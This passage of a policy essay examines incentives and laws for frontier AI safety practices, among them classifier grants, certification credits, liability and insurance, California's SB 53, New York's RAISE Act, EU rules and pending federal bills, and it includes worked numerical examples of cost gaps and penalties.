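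For classifiers, research grants look more useful than the purchase subsidies that helped solar power, since most of the known savings came from better designs. Evaluations need money for experts and trials, and a public evaluator could spread that cost across companies. In the United States, that evaluator could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and describes a proposal to authorize $100 million. Two human trials a year would cost a total of $3.8 million, about a quarter of the current budget but less than 4% of the proposed one.

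### Helping customers see what is safe

Customers can't favor safer AI systems if they can't tell which ones are safer. Arbel suggests certifying AI systems and giving buyers of certified systems a tax credit, perhaps 10% of the price. Foreign developers would want certification too. He notes that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers adapted their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits.

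Certification alone might be enough for faults that hurt the buyer, such as a bank's chatbot leaking customer data. The tax credit would give buyers a reason to care about faults that hurt only other people.

But a certifier needs a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and Arbel accepts that AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt yet. If certification relied on benchmarks whose scores rise with general ability, the credit would go mainly to the most capable models, whose developers need it least.

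Arbel also wants public awards for safety. He cites a US government programme that recognizes safe workplaces, where injury rates are about half the industry average. Careful employers are more likely to join such a programme, so the difference doesn't show how much recognition reduces injuries. He also points to the American nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 without waiting for regulators to impose the same norms. But nuclear operators already needed a federal licence, and the regulator could shut down their plants.

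### When liability and insurance make firms safer

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes others, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. Lawmakers don't need to know which safety method is best, because the developer can look for the cheapest one that works. But this incentive is much weaker when the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, which legal scholars call being judgment-proof.

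Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safety measure that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance, saving society an average of $5 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the measure would save it an average of only $500 million a year, and it declines to adopt the measure.

Compulsory insurance could change that decision. If the developer had to carry $500 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year without the measure and $2.5 billion with it. The saving of $2.5 billion a year would cover the cost of the measure.

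Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge riskier clients more, make them pay part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. They have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. But some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to treat safety as a formality.

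Trout thinks insurers can help most where ordinary market pressure is weakest, as with disasters that hurt people who never bought the product. He sees a lot of potential for this in frontier AI, where developers are racing for market share and tend to be overconfident and to underinvest in safety research that rivals could copy.

Insurers would struggle to realize that potential. They can price car crashes well because crashes are common and mostly independent. An AI catastrophe has no history of losses, the risk changes with each new model, and one event could affect many clients at once. The sums are also very large. The insurance system for American nuclear plants can pay out about $16 billion after an accident, only 3% of the cover in the example. A severe enough disaster might leave no insurer able to pay.

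Trout favours insurance but doesn't expect a suitable market to form by itself, so he recommends requiring a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophes from a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to care how safe the others are. He would not let a developer use its own subsidiary as the insurer. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which could benefit from such a market, though it didn't fund his research.

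American lawmakers have proposed both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models. The Senate bill would give the public more information about AI systems, but developers would have less to lose from causing harm.

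### What the laws in force require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* emphasizes that oversight continues after a release, through annual updates to the framework and quarterly summaries for regulators. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people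 or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to the California model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed version dropped the ban. Illinois has since enacted a third law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

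Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI the closest existing law to SB 53. The European rules require more than SB 53 does. Developers must document their models for regulators and for businesses that build on them. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

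| Law | Does it require risk tests? | Can regulators stop a release? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only those in the developer's own framework | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only those in the developer's own framework | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
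| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Yes, for models with systemic risk | They can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only a "disclosure of intentions". An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and prohibited some releases, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

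That description is slightly too harsh, because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, but companies still write them, so they have a reason to promise less. That may be part of why leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause as these laws were arriving. Competition could explain this just as well, but lawmakers should expect companies to promise less whenever a promise is burdensome to keep.

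### Have the laws changed what developers do?

There seems to be no published study that compares developers' testing before and after these laws took effect. The evidence on publication is a little better. Large developers updated their safety frameworks just before the deadlines, which suggests that the laws had some effect. The updates don't show that developers ran more tests or acted differently on the results.

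To find out whether SB 53 led more developers to publish the results of their risk tests, researchers could repeat the count that Wan and colleagues made before the law took effect. If publication rose much faster among companies that the law covers than among smaller ones, the law would be a likely cause.

Public documents may also not show the full effect, because European rules let developers give much of this information to regulators privately. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company without a full public framework, such as Mistral, reports privately or has done little.

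California's SB 53 may be useful even if it only produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma the law addresses, in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too soon or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it. Ziosi thinks the state still needs better evaluators and fuller reports on serious incidents.

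### What would the federal bills compel?

Congress has not passed any of its three main proposals for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would compel |
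|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Meeting federal safety standards, obeying any limits on how fast capabilities grow, and paying for unintended actions that models take against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Getting approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

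The FRONTIER Act would still require a good deal of reporting if it kept the main features of its first version. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on the developer's size.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. Its regulator could limit capability growth and require human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. This matters because a developer can use a dangerous model in its own research without releasing it.

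*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. AI models nearly saturated METR's new set of test tasks within about a month, so standards written 18 months ahead could be out of date by the time they applied.

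*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

The federal government is already pressuring developers without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The White House Accord that companies signed in September had no deadlines, so with this one its voluntary audits are starting to look more like a requirement. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress should require independent monitors at every company. A voluntary scheme may miss the least careful companies.

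The strength of a legal duty to test models depends on the body that tests them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can go ahead. If the deadline were four weeks and a trial took eight, a developer could legally release a model before the results were known. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

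### The case against mandates

People disagree about how much of a burden safety testing is. In a debate on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the writer Scott Alexander estimated that testing directly adds about 0.1% to the cost of training a model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay bring the total closer to 1%. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog, accepts 1–2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but thinks the main problem is that coordinating with evaluators slows down the whole organization and puts a "structural limit on velocity".

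Both could be right, because a safety practice can cost little to carry out but cause a delay that costs far more. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, 1% of the training cost is $10 million. In Gan's model of the AI race, arriving a month after two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%. If the market is worth $1 trillion, that delay costs the developer about $16 billion in expected value. A rule that slowed all three equally would avoid most of this loss, but an American rule might not slow developers in other countries.

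One participant in the debate pointed out that leading developers already do much of the testing that the bills would require. A mandate would therefore cost these developers less than it seems, but it would also do less to change their testing.

Mandates can also lock in one technique, as the 1979 sulphur standard did with scrubbers. A law in early 2025 requiring developers to screen every exchange with a separate classifier would have entrenched that method, even though Anthropic had a far cheaper alternative within a year. AEI prefers mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Lawmakers could instead set a maximum failure rate and let developers choose the method, but regulators would have to keep updating the test.

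Another objection is that rules protect large companies from new competitors. Testing that costs $5 million takes 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% at one that earns $20 million. SB 53's revenue threshold and the FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem, though a small company could still build a dangerous model.

Large companies may also try to shape the rules in their favour. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have prevented stronger regulation later. If so, the company stood to gain from either a weak law or no law.

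Weak rules can even make AI less safe if they apply to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, their profits are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

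Here β₀ is the model's safety when the developer hands it over, and β₁ is the safety of the final product. Each unit of final safety earns r in revenue, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each company.

Suppose r is 4, both cost constants are 1, and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds one unit of safety, so the product reaches 2 and each company earns 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 1.6, the developer can stop working on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The developer's revenue falls from 4 to 3.2, but it saves its cost of 1, so its profit rises to 3.2. The specialist still earns 0.64 and stays in business, so the rule has reduced safety from 2 to 1.6.

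Regulating the developer as well solves the problem. If the developer must provide a safety level of at least 1.2, the specialist still adds 1, and the product reaches 2.2. With a slightly different split of revenue, both companies also earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to contribute to safety.

The model therefore gives a reason not to regulate only the businesses that adapt AI. SB 53, the European rules and the three federal proposals all cover the original developers. The danger of regulating only the adapting businesses also depends on the market. In Tsoy's contrary model, competition leads these businesses to invest heavily in safety without any rule.

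### Matching policies to three practices

The table uses a hypothetical developer that spends $2 billion a year on computing to run its models and loses $1 billion in sales for each month it delays a new one. The classifier's cost assumes 1% extra computing, and the evaluation's cost is close to the earlier estimate for a year of trials and tests. The private benefits are invented to show how the choice of policy depends on the gap.

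| Practice | Private cost | Private benefit | Gap | Lightest policy likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million | Disclosure of how well it works, backed by liability |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | Public funding, with a legal duty to allow testing and publish results |
| Three-month delay | $3 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.8 billion | A rule or order that covers all leading developers |

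Developers need only a small additional incentive to use the classifier. If they had to publish how much misuse their classifiers missed, a good result might attract enough customers to make the classifier worth its cost. The risk of a lawsuit would add to the incentive. Incident reports could reveal lapses like the one that left Anthropic's contractors without biological weapons filters. This combination wouldn't work for models that people download and run privately.

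The evaluation has a smaller gap but needs a stronger policy. A $4 million grant would close the gap, but the developer could still refuse to test a model if it feared that a bad result would delay the launch or help someone sue. A legal duty to test removes that choice. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $8 million to make testing worthwhile. California's maximum of $1 million would be too low by itself. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

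For the delay, the same calculation gives a fine of more than $5.6 billion, and a government is unlikely to pay the developer $2.8 billion to wait. Regulators would need the power to stop the release directly, as the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would allow. If they ordered every leading developer to wait, each would lose fewer customers to rivals during the delay. Neither act could impose a delay on developers that operate entirely abroad, so a long delay would probably require an agreement between governments as well.
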